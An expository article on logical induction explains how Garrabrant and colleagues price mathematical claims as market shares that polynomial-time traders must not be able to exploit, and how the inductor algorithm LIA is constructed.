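# Computational efficiency assumptions in logical induction

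## Pricing mathematical claims before they are proved

Logical induction is a theory of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The theory treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A probability of 70 per cent for Goldbach's conjecture (the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) means that the reasoner will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that is worth one dollar if the conjecture is true. Prices change as the reasoner computes more and as proofs come in. The prices count as good if no betting strategy that runs in a reasonable amount of time can make unlimited money against them at limited risk. The theory takes its definition of "reasonable", polynomial time, from computer science.

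Logical induction addresses logical uncertainty, which is doubt about a claim that thinking alone could settle. Both mathematicians and computer programs face it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces it through programs that decide whether to cooperate with one another by looking for a proof within a fixed budget. These programs have no way to act on a claim that looks likely but that they haven't proved. Logical induction is one proposal for handling such claims.

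### Why probability requires omniscience

An observer who knows exactly which program a computer runs may still be unsure of its output. The input may have come from a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case thinking longer won't reveal the result. Probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty well. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the observer has not worked it out. The observer could then settle the question by calculation alone, without observing anything more.

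Ordinary probability theory has no room for doubt about mathematical claims that one has not yet had time to check. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is true as a matter of mathematics, so "1+1=2" implies φ in the logician's sense that φ is never false when "1+1=2" is true. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same reasoning requires its probability to be zero. A probability of 10 per cent therefore breaks the law whether φ is true or false, even though a sensible person with no time to calculate would choose it.

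A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be certain of every logical truth, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back to at least Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) illustrates it with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would need to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

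A well-known argument makes the laws of probability hard to give up. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that if someone's probabilities break the laws, and the person will take any bet at the corresponding odds, a bookie can offer a Dutch book, which is a set of bets on which the person loses money however things turn out. Ellery Eells pointed out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the bookie may know no more about the world than the victim does, and needs only skill in logic and mathematics. Suppose φ is a theorem and the reasoner sells shares that pay $1 if φ is true for 10 cents each. A bookie who has found the proof can buy them and make 90 cents on each. A bookie who knows a theorem the reasoner doesn't can always win in this way, so only a reasoner who knows every theorem is safe from all bookies.

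### Limiting the bookie

Hacking's remedy was to limit the bookie to what the reasoner knows, about logic as well as facts. Hacking also used "know" in a strict sense, in which someone can know p and know that p implies q, but not know q because they have not put the two together. Eells thought this excused far too much. If a reasoner has not noticed an inconsistency in their own probabilities, neither has the bookie, so the reasoner passes the test by being unaware of the mistake.

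The philosopher Daniel Garber had proposed in 1983 that a reasoner should recognise every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") within a chosen language, but could be ignorant of other logical truths. Eells objected that this required the reasoner to be certain of true formulas too long for anybody to check, yet allowed it to doubt that everything red is red, because "everything" lies outside propositional logic. He concluded that what a reasoner must recognise should depend on the complexity of the logical facts, but he did not try to say how to measure that complexity.

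Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applied it to the problem of logical omniscience, using an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can work out whether 43 × 37 = 1591 but cannot find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson attributes the difference to people having a fast method for multiplying numbers but not for factoring them. He recommends describing what someone knows by the infinite families of questions they can answer quickly, rather than by single answers.

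Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit Aaronson's argument as an inspiration, put the computational limit on the bookie, who must calculate each day's bets with a polynomial-time program. Unlike Hacking's bookie, theirs can spot mistakes that the reasoner has missed.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on a problem of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds any such bound as n grows. The last column of the table shows how long 2ⁿ steps would take on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

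| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The same machine gets through 10,000 steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

The gap matters for mathematics because the obvious way to search for proofs takes exponential time. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered the task of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always do this by trying every string of n symbols, of which there are 2ⁿ if the alphabet has two. Whether a polynomial-time method exists is the P versus NP problem, and Aaronson reports that practically all complexity theorists assume none does. On that assumption, a polynomial-time bookie cannot determine in general which statements have proofs of a given length,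 so it needs some faster way to beat the market.

Treating "polynomial" as a synonym for "fast" is a convention. Aaronson points out that an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is useless even though it is polynomial, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but quite practical. He defends the convention by arguing that such cases seldom come up and that polynomial time is a stable notion, since it hardly depends on the computer's design and a polynomial-time program that calls another one as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time.

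Polynomial time separates easy problems from hard ones only as the input size n grows without end, so it cannot measure the difficulty of a fixed problem. Perfect chess on the ordinary board might take 10⁶⁰ steps, but because the board never grows, that number is a constant and counts as polynomial. Aaronson therefore claims that complexity theory deals with omniscience in a limiting case, where the questions keep getting larger, and that a satisfying account of everyday knowledge is still missing. Logical induction has the same restriction, because its guarantees concern infinite sequences of days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have only poor bounds on how soon good behaviour begins.

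### The criterion

The formal definition starts from a theory, which here means a consistent set of axioms that a computer can list. The example throughout is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The process runs in stages called days, numbered from 1. The amount of computing in a day is not fixed.

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, ..., one for each day. The price of a sentence φ on day n, P_n(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1 that one can read as the probability the reasoner gives φ that day. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

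The reasoner learns what has been proved from a *deductive process*, D, which is a computable, growing sequence of finite sets of sentences. The set D_n contains the sentences proved by day n. In the standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a public database, and the reasoner's task is to set good prices for sentences before their proofs appear there.

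Until a proof arrives, a share has no settled value, so the definition values portfolios using *plausible worlds*. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys propositional logic, and makes everything in D_n true. Propositional logic contains no rules about numbers, so before a proof of "1+1=2" reaches D, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1 is not 2. As D grows, fewer worlds remain plausible.

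In this theory, a *trader* takes the place of the bookie. A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. Each strategy is a formula that converts the prices so far, including the current day's, into orders to buy and sell. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ costs 60 cents. A trader can sell shares it does not hold, but it then owes a dollar for each one whose sentence is true. The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a small change in the orders. Otherwise, a trader might switch from buying to selling without there being a price at which it does neither. A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program, given n, can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

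Whether a trader has beaten the market depends on what its cash and shares on each day n would be worth in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader *exploits* the market relative to D if the set of all these values has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to D. Such a market is called a *logical inductor* over D. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

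### A market that fails the test

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, whatever happens. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose, for example, that the sentence appears in D on day 100 and that nothing in D settles it sooner.

After n days the trader has paid n/2 dollars and holds n shares. The shares are worth n dollars in a world where the sentence is true and nothing in a world where it is false, so the trader is either n/2 dollars ahead or n/2 dollars behind. Both kinds of world are plausible through day 99. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world.

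| Day | Paid so far | Net worth if the sentence is false | Net worth if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | −$5 | +$5 |
| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | +$49.50 |
| 100 | $50 | no such plausible world | +$50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | no such plausible world | +$500 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | no such plausible world | +$5,000 |

The trader's net worth never falls below −$49.50 in any plausible world and rises without limit, so the trader exploits the market. The strategy "buy one share" takes almost no computing, so the trader is efficiently computable, and the market is therefore not a logical inductor. The trader did not need to predict when the proof would come. A later proof would have lowered the floor, but the trader's possible losses would still have been bounded.

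The lower bound prevents gambling from counting as exploitation. If the trader spends the same 50 cents a day on a sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, worlds in which the sentence is false always remain plausible. The possible loss then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market, however large the gain would be in the other worlds.

A logical inductor can also misprice a simple truth for a very long time, provided that it eventually corrects the price. This is because a trader exploits the market only if its possible profits have no upper bound. If the market keeps "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a thousand days and then raises it to a dollar, a trader who bought one share a day makes $500 in total. That profit is fixed, so it would not count as exploitation even if it were much larger.

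The market must also correct its prices quickly enough. Suppose the trader buys one share each day, and the market charges 1 − 1/n dollars on day n. The price approaches the correct value of one dollar, rising from 50 cents on day 2 to 90 cents on day 10 and 99 cents on day 100. Once the proof has appeared, the share bought on day n has earned 1/n dollars. The trader's total profit is then the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which reaches about $7.50 after a thousand days and $14.40 after a million. Because this sum grows without limit, the trader exploits the market. If the error instead started at 50 cents and halved each day, the same trader's total profit would never reach a dollar.

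A trader can exploit a market without buying any sentence that D ever proves. This can happen if neither φ nor ψ has a proof in Peano arithmetic but "φ or ψ" does. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is in D, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely. The criterion therefore constrains how prices relate to one another, including the prices of sentences that are never proved or disproved.

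### One condition and its consequences

Garrabrant and colleagues derive calibration and the convergence of prices from the criterion, which does not explicitly require either of them. They sort their results into twelve groups, and the appendices contain about fifty proofs. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that they designed logical inductors to meet just two requirements, that the prices are computable and that efficient traders cannot exploit them. Ten further properties from the earlier literature on logical uncertainty follow from these two.

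The usual proof begins by supposing that a market lacks some property, and describes a trader who would profit from the lack. The convergence theorem, by which the price of each sentence approaches a limit, shows how this goes. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and climbing back above 60 cents for ever, a trader could buy low and sell high, and make at least 20 cents each time round. A logical inductor leaves no such opening, so its prices cannot swing like this. (The full proof has to replace these abrupt decisions with continuous ones.)

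This trader tracks the price of a single sentence and does almost no computation. Other guarantees seem to depend much more on what a fast program can compute. For example, a logical inductor learns to price claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents when the digits are too remote for any fast program to predict. It would lose heavily at that price to a trader with unlimited time, who could compute every digit before betting.

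Garrabrant and colleagues write that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition", and that they chose it partly for its convenient mathematical properties.

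## What the definitions limit in time and what they leave unlimited

The definition of a logical inductor limits traders to polynomial time, and the same limit applies to the sequences of sentences and numbers used in the theorems about logical inductors. The market and the deductive process only have to be computable, which means that for each of them some program produces every item in a finite number of steps, with no limit on that number.

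| Object | What it supplies for day n | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | a formula for buying and selling | polynomial in n |
| Sequence of sentences in a theorem | one sentence, φ_n | polynomial in n |
| Sequence of thresholds in a theorem | one number, such as a probability p_n | polynomial in n |
| Market | the price list P_n | any finite time |
| Deductive process | the finite set D_n | any finite time |

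Day numbers therefore don't measure elapsed time. On day 100, a trader limited to n² steps has 10,000 steps to write its formula, while the market may use 10¹⁰⁰ steps to compute its prices for the same day. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a logical inductor outpaces deduction, they are comparing day numbers. The market gives a theorem a high price on an earlier day than the one on which D proves it, but computing that price may take longer than finding the proof.

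### Efficiently computable sequences

An infinite sequence x_1, x_2, ... is *efficiently computable* if a single program, given n, outputs x_n in a number of steps polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues specify that n is written in unary, as a string of n marks. The notation matters because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, and 1,000,000 is only seven digits long in ordinary notation. On day 1,000,000, a program limited to the square of the input length would have 49 steps in ordinary notation and a trillion in unary.

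The definition restricts whole sequences but not any finite part of one. A program can contain a fixed list of facts in its code, and looking them up takes the same time however hard they were to discover. Garrabrant and colleagues use this freedom in their proof that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Their trader does nothing until some day s, by which time the relevant theorem has appeared in D and the prices have nearly settled. There may be no general method for calculating s, but the trader is still efficiently computable because some program has the right value of s written into it. The criterion forbids exploitation by any such program, even if no one could identify it in advance.

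The theorems require efficiently computable sequences of sentences because the trader in the proof has to write down φ_n on day n. Writing a sentence down can take far less computation than deciding whether it is true. The Ackermann function Ack, for example, is computable but grows so fast that Ack(3,3) is 61 and Ack(4,4) is too large to write out in digits. The sentence "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7" is still short for large n, because it contains the definition of Ack and not the value of Ack(n,n). The sequence is therefore efficiently computable, although no physical computer could check its fourth sentence directly. Similarly, a program's source code can be quick to write out even if the program would run for trillions of years.

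Without the limit on thresholds, some of the theorems would be false. Under one of them, if the gap between p_n and the limiting price of φ_n vanishes as n grows, so does the gap between p_n and the price of φ_n from day n onward. Let φ_n be the sentence that digit number Ack(n,n) is a 7, and let p_n be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it isn't. Peano arithmetic can settle each of these sentences, so the limiting price of φ_n is exactly p_n. If the theorem covered these thresholds, the market would have to price nearly every φ_n correctly by day n. But if fast programs cannot predict the digits, the price on day n should be about 10 cents. There is no contradiction because, on the same assumption, no fast program can produce the thresholds either, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

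Because the limit is polynomial time, taking every second item of an efficiently computable sequence, or items 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, gives another efficiently computable sequence. A theorem about the nth sentence on day n therefore covers faster schedules too. Applying it separately to the odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences shows that the market learns to handle two sentences a day, and applying it to the square-numbered ones shows that the market learns to handle sentence n² by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would yield "dumber" inductors that run faster. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* loosens the limit instead, defining a version with exponential-time traders.

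### The deductive process has no time limit

Traders must run in polynomial time, but the definition of a deductive process sets no such limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the deductive process as slow, which could easily suggest that the limit applies to it too.

The standard example of a deductive process in "Logical Induction", where D_n contains the theorems that have a proof of at most n characters, would exceed a polynomial time limit. The obvious way to compute D_n is to check every string of up to n characters. Each check is quick, but with an alphabet of 50 characters there are about 10³⁴ strings of length 20. A machine that checked a billion strings a second would need about 300 quadrillion years to finish day 20. A trader limited to n³ steps can take 8,000 steps on that day.

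Even if P equals NP, a better search algorithm would not make the example run in polynomial time, because D_n is too long to write down in that time. Every sentence of the form "A or not A" is a theorem, and its proof is only a few times longer than the sentence. D_n contains this theorem for every sentence A short enough for the proof to fit in n characters, and the number of such sentences grows exponentially with n.

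The example limits what D reveals by day n, since theorems with longer proofs are revealed later, but it doesn't limit how long a computer needs to find the theorems that D reveals. A different process might add just one sentence on day n, stating whether digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7, but no physical computer could work out the sentence for day 4 by calculating the digit. Another process might run a theorem-proving program for n steps on day n and reveal whatever the program has found, which would be quick to compute. The definition accepts both, and it would also accept a process that reveals, on day n, every theorem with a proof of up to Ack(n,n) characters.

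The definition of exploitation makes sense without a time limit on D because it uses D_n only to determine which worlds are plausible on day n. The time it takes to compute D_n doesn't affect what a trader's shares are worth in those worlds.

Because D must be computable, for any schedule that a program can calculate from the lengths of sentences, D proves some theorem later than the schedule says. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic by calculating the sentence's scheduled day, computing D up to that day, and checking whether D had proved the sentence. Logicians have proved that no program can decide this. The market therefore always has theorems to price before D proves them.

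### What a trader computes

A trader's program receives only the number n, not any prices. It writes a formula in which symbols such as P_5(φ) stand for prices. Evaluating the formula is a separate step, in which the actual prices replace the symbols to give the day's orders. *Bounded oracle induction*, which redevelops the theory with a different mathematical tool, makes the same distinction between the algorithm that outputs a trading circuit and the circuit itself, and also presents a variant without it.

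Garrabrant and colleagues call the permitted formulas *expressible features*. A formula can combine price symbols and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, or using 1/max(1, x), a form of division that never divides by zero. For example, max(0, P_6(φ) − P_7(ψ)) compares the price of φ on day 6 with the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices are 50 cents and 20 cents, its value is 0.3, and if ψ costs more than φ, its value is 0. From day 7 on, a trader could use this value as the number of shares to buy. They regard the exact list of operations as somewhat arbitrary, so long as the formulas are continuous, quick to write and flexible enough to detect many kinds of mispricing.

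The time limit applies to writing the formula, not to evaluating it. Writing the symbol P_5(φ) takes a few steps, even if the market's program would need trillions of years to compute the price. Traders can therefore respond to the results of calculations they could never carry out themselves.

This free access to prices has two restrictions. First, a trader's program must fix which sentences to trade and which prices to consult before it reads any price, so prices can affect only the quantities traded. Second, those quantities must change continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot buy one share of φ whenever the price is below 40 cents and none otherwise. It can buy a full share at 39 cents or below, nothing at 40 cents or above, and a proportionate fraction in between, such as half a share at 39.5 cents. The price range over which the quantity changes can be arbitrarily narrow, but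 its width cannot be zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a strategy that compares φ with its double negation, "not-not-φ". Propositional logic makes these two sentences equivalent, so every plausible world gives them the same truth value. On day 5, the strategy places these orders:

- buy P_5(not-not-φ) − P_5(φ) shares of φ;
- buy P_5(φ) − P_5(not-not-φ) shares of not-not-φ.

A negative quantity means a sale. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 55 cents. The trader buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of not-not-φ for 8.25 cents. It keeps the 2.25-cent difference whether or not φ is true, because the shares it holds and the shares it owes cancel out. If the prices were swapped, the same formula would reverse the orders and make the same profit. If the prices were equal, it would place no orders. The trader can therefore use this strategy without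 knowing whether φ is true or what φ is about.

The profit is the square of the gap between the two prices, here 0.15 × 0.15 dollars. A trader who repeats the strategy every day never loses money, so in a logical inductor the sum of the squared gaps must stay finite, and the gap must shrink to zero. The formula can also use the day number. If the gap on day n were 1/n dollars, the basic strategy would never make more than $1.65 in total. A trader who multiplied every order by n would make 1/n dollars on day n, for a total that grows without limit.

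Because the program starts from n alone each day, a trader has no record of its earlier trades and has to recompute them inside the formula. In the full proof that prices converge, for example, the trader buys φ when its price is low, sells when its price is high, and never holds more than one share. Its formula for day n starts at day 1 and uses each day's prices to define what the trader would have bought or sold and how much it would then have held. This takes 3n + 2 lines (302 on day 100), which a program can write in polynomial time.

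### How traders find out about proofs

A trader does not receive the sentences in D_n as input. A trader that needs to know what D has proved must run D's program itself, and the standard example shows that computing D_n on day n can take far longer than a trader's time limit allows.

Garrabrant and colleagues get round this by letting the trader detect late that a bet has been settled. Their proof that a logical inductor learns the right price for unpredictable digits uses a trader that must keep track of which bets D has settled. They define Open(φ, n) as 0 if D_n settles φ by propositional logic and 1 if it doesn't. This function can be extremely slow to compute, so they define a fast substitute called MO, for "maybe open". To find MO(φ, n), the trader's program runs the calculations of Open(φ, 1), Open(φ, 2) and so on up to Open(φ, n), for at most n steps each. If any of them finishes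 with the answer 0, MO(φ, n) is 0. Otherwise it is 1. The whole procedure takes on the order of n² steps.

Suppose that D settles φ on day 10, that a program needs 3 million steps to confirm this, and that the calculations for later days are no quicker. On day 10, the trader can run only ten steps of the calculation, so it still classes φ as maybe open. From day 3,000,000 on, the calculation finishes within the limit, and the trader classes φ as settled. The trader eventually does this for every sentence that D settles, because each calculation takes a finite number of steps and the limit, which is n steps on day n, eventually reaches that number. The trader also never classes a sentence as settled before D has settled it.

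Learning the outcomes of its bets late slows the trader but doesn't stop it from exploiting a market. To limit its possible losses, the trader keeps its unsettled bets to one share in total, so it may have to wait millions of days before it can bet again. But the definition of exploitation sets no deadline. If the market keeps underpricing the digits, the trader makes a small average profit on its bets and can always place more, so its total profit has no upper bound. Delays do matter for some of the calibration theorems, which include a condition on how quickly a program can discover earlier results.

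Running D's program works only because the original theory requires D to be computable. If D's output were coin tosses or sensor readings, no program could compute that output from n. Garrabrant and colleagues note that adding coin toss results to the axioms would break their rule that a computer can list the axioms. They say one could build a logical inductor with access to randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day, but they do not pursue the idea.

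If D did not have to be computable and nothing else changed, the criterion would be too easy to satisfy. Suppose D announces the result of toss n on day n, but the market keeps "toss n is heads" at 50 cents until two days after the announcement. A trader that could read D would buy on the day after each announcement of heads and sell on the day after each announcement of tails, making 50 cents every time. A trader whose program receives only n cannot compute the toss or infer it from the price, so it has to guess. It would be right about half the time and could not reliably profit from the market's delay.

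A later proposal fixes this by giving traders D's output. On day n, a trader's program receives n and the sentences that D had produced by day n − 1, and returns a trading strategy of the original kind. The trader is efficiently computable if the program runs in time polynomial in n plus the total length of those sentences. The definition of exploitation and the algorithm for building an inductor need matching changes. The proposal states without proof that the modified algorithm meets the modified criterion.

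To handle a sensor, the proposal adds a symbol S to the language, where S(n) means that the sensor's nth bit is 1. On day n, D produces either S(n) or its negation, along with any consequences it can deduce from the bits so far. If the sensor supplies more data as time goes on, D can release a larger batch of bits each day. A program can calculate everything else D produces from the bits, so traders need only the bits.

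Counting the length of D's output toward traders' time limits gives them enough time to read it, but can make them much more powerful. In the standard example, D_n is exponentially long, so a trader that runs in time polynomial in the length of D_n may take exponentially many steps in n. Such a trader could compute the first 2ⁿ digits of π before betting on day n, which no trader in the original theory has time to do. A sensor that supplies one bit a day has supplied only about n bits by day n, so a trader that receives just those bits still runs in time polynomial in n.

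## How an inductor is built and why it is so slow

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one, an algorithm called LIA. It simulates a market of all polynomial-time traders and each day searches for prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit.

LIA must deal with infinitely many polynomial-time traders in a finite time each day. The traders also respond to the current day's prices, so their orders and the prices depend on each other. LIA can handle this circularity because each trader supplies a formula instead of a fixed order. LIA can put trial prices into the formula and calculate what the trader would do.

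The construction has four parts.

| Part | What it does | Uses the time limit on traders? | Uses the deductive process D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of traders | produces every polynomial-time trader, one after another | yes | no |
| Budgeter | caps a trader's possible losses | no | yes |
| TradingFirm | adds the capped traders together into one | no | only through Budgeter |
| MarketMaker | finds prices that the combined trader cannot beat | no | no |

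### Listing the traders

LIA needs a program that lists only polynomial-time traders and eventually lists each of them. No program can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues give each program a time limit. They list every pair of a program and a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. To get the kth trader's strategy for day n, they run the kth program on input n and stop it after the number of steps given by the kth polynomial at n. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader places no orders that day.

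Suppose a program takes n³ steps on input n. It finishes in time only through day 100 if its clock allows 100n² steps, but always finishes if its clock allows n³. The clock ensures that every trader on the list runs in polynomial time. The list includes every polynomial-time trader, because each one appears at least once with a clock that allows it enough steps. Most traders appear many times, which does no harm.

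The construction uses the polynomial limit only in this step. Without some limit of this kind, the list could not exist. If a program could list every computable trader, one could define a new trader that, on day n, runs the nth trader's program and orders one more share of "1+1=2" than that trader does. The new trader is computable because every program on the list finishes. But it differs from the nth trader on day n, for every n, so it is not on the list.

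Applied to the list of clocked traders, the same recipe still produces a computable trader that is not on the list. But this trader does not run in polynomial time, so the list can still contain every trader that does. To place its orders for day n, the new trader has to run the nth program on the list, and no single polynomial bounds the time this takes, because the clocks on the list allow n steps, n² steps, n³ steps and every higher power.

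A program can list linear-time or exponential-time traders just as easily by using different clocks. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the method would work equally well with linear-time traders, although the resulting market would lack some of the desirable properties.

### Setting prices against one trader

MarketMaker takes a single trader's formula for day n and the prices from earlier days, and searches for prices at which the day's trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

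Garrabrant and colleagues first prove that there are always prices at which the trader gains nothing. Their proof uses a rule that adjusts the price of each sentence. The rule raises the price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. For example, if the trader would buy 0.2 shares of φ at 50 cents, the rule raises the price to 70 cents. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, and they admit that this is odd, but the proof needs only the rule's fixed points, which are the price lists that it leaves unchanged.

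If the rule leaves the price of φ unchanged, then one of the following holds:

- the trader does not trade φ;
- the trader buys φ, and the price is already one dollar;
- the trader sells φ, and the price is already zero.

A share bought for a dollar can never be worth more than a dollar, and a trader cannot gain by giving shares away. The trader therefore makes no profit at a fixed point, whichever sentences are true.

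Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. If a continuous rule sends each point of a solid cube to a point in the same cube, at least one point stays where it is. This holds for a cube with any finite number of dimensions. A list of prices for 20 sentences is a point in a 20-dimensional cube, because each price lies between 0 and 1. The adjustment rule is continuous because the trader's formula is, which is why the definition of a trader requires continuity.

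Some fixed points are easy to find by hand. If a trader buys one share of φ whatever the price, the only fixed point is a price of one dollar. If it buys at 39 cents or below and tapers off to nothing at 40 cents, every price from 40 cents up is a fixed point. For the trader that compares φ with not-not-φ, the fixed points are the price lists in which the two sentences have the same price.

Brouwer's theorem does not give a way to find the fixed point, and the prices there may be irrational, while LIA's prices must be rational. For example, a trader that orders 1/2 − P_n(φ)² shares of φ stops trading only when the price is 1/√2, which is irrational. MarketMaker therefore accepts prices that are close to a fixed point. Because the trader's formula is continuous, prices that are close enough limit the trader's gain to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. MarketMaker goes through all possible lists of rational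 prices, one by one, until it finds one that meets this limit.

The following table shows how some trial prices fare against this trader. A negative order is a sale.

| Trial price | Shares ordered | Largest possible gain | Passes on day 10 (limit $0.00098)? | Passes on day 20 (limit $0.00000095)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.01 | $0.003 | no | no |
| 0.707 | 0.00015 | $0.00004 | yes | no |
| 0.707107 | −0.0000003 | $0.0000002 | yes | yes |

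The price has to be right to three decimal places on day 10 and to six on day 20. On day 1, when the limit is 50 cents, even a price of zero passes, because the trader gets half a share for free and can earn at most 50 cents from it.

The trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and 12.5 cents on day 3, so after n days its total gain is at most 1 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars. A trader whose gains never reach a dollar does not exploit the market, so MarketMaker alone can keep any single trader from exploiting it.

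MarketMaker achieves this without using what D has proved. It tests each price list against every way of assigning true and false to the sentences the trader trades, including assignments that break the rules of propositional logic, such as one that makes φ true and not-not-φ false. The limit on the trader's gains therefore holds whatever D proves later. MarketMaker gives a price of zero to every sentence the trader does not trade.

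### Capping losses

If LIA added up the formulas of all the traders on its list and handed the total to MarketMaker, a trader could still exploit the market, because MarketMaker only limits the gains of the total. Suppose one trader makes a dollar every day and another loses two dollars every day. Together they lose a dollar a day, which MarketMaker would accept, even though the first trader is exploiting the market.

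Budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. Each day, it calculates what the trader's holdings would be worth in every plausible world. If the day's orders could bring the trader's total loss above b dollars in any of these worlds, Budgeter scales them all down by the same factor.

For example, suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and is already $8 down in some plausible world. It now places orders that would lose another $5 in that world, and no other plausible world is worse. Only $2 of the budget remains, so Budgeter multiplies the orders by 2/5. It then blocks all the trader's orders from the next day on, because the original orders would have exceeded the budget. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader that never reaches its limit.

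Whether a trader exploits the market can depend on the choice of budget. For example, the earlier trader buys one share of "1+1=2" each day in a market where the price is always 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 100. Before then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds every share loses 50 cents.

| Budget | Last day of trading | Final profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | day 20 | $10 |
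| $49 | day 98 | $49 |
| $50 | none, it trades for ever | no limit |

With a budget of $50 or more, the trader is never down more than $49.50 and keeps buying after the proof appears. More generally, a trader that exploits a market can lose only a limited amount, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged and the capped version exploits the market too. There may be no way to calculate a large enough budget in advance, so LIA includes a version of each trader for every possible budget.

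Budgeter is the only part of LIA that uses D, so LIA learns from proofs only through the budgets. Before D settles φ, traders that keep buying it and traders that keep selling it both risk running out of money, because φ is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. Once D has proved φ, buying it can no longer lose money, so any buyer still within its budget can continue indefinitely. A trader that sells φ below a dollar now loses on each share in every plausible world. If the price stayed well below a dollar, the sellers would use up their budgets, and MarketMaker would have to raise the price to stop the remaining buyers from making a profit.

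LIA needs no information about what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that D could supply only numbered labels and the logical connections between them, such as "sentence 4,017 is true" and "sentence 88 or sentence 5,230 is true". If the labels stand for sentences of arithmetic and D lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, LIA's prices for arithmetical claims still become accurate.

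### Combining infinitely many traders

TradingFirm adds the capped traders' orders together. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so traders further down the list and versions with larger budgets count less. For example, the first trader's $1 version has a weight of 1/4, while the third trader's $5 version has a weight of 1/256. TradingFirm also keeps the kth trader out of the market until day k.

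The weights keep the combined trader's possible losses small. The version of trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so it can cost the combined trader at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars. For the first trader, these amounts are 1/4, 2/8, 3/16, 4/32 and so on, which add up to a dollar. This sum halves with each subsequent trader, so the total for all traders and budgets is two dollars.

If any polynomial-time trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too. Skipping the first k − 1 days changes that trader's total by only a fixed amount, so the delayed trader still exploits the market, and so does a version of it with a large enough budget. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains and loses at most two dollars in total on all the others, so its gains are unlimited and its losses are bounded.

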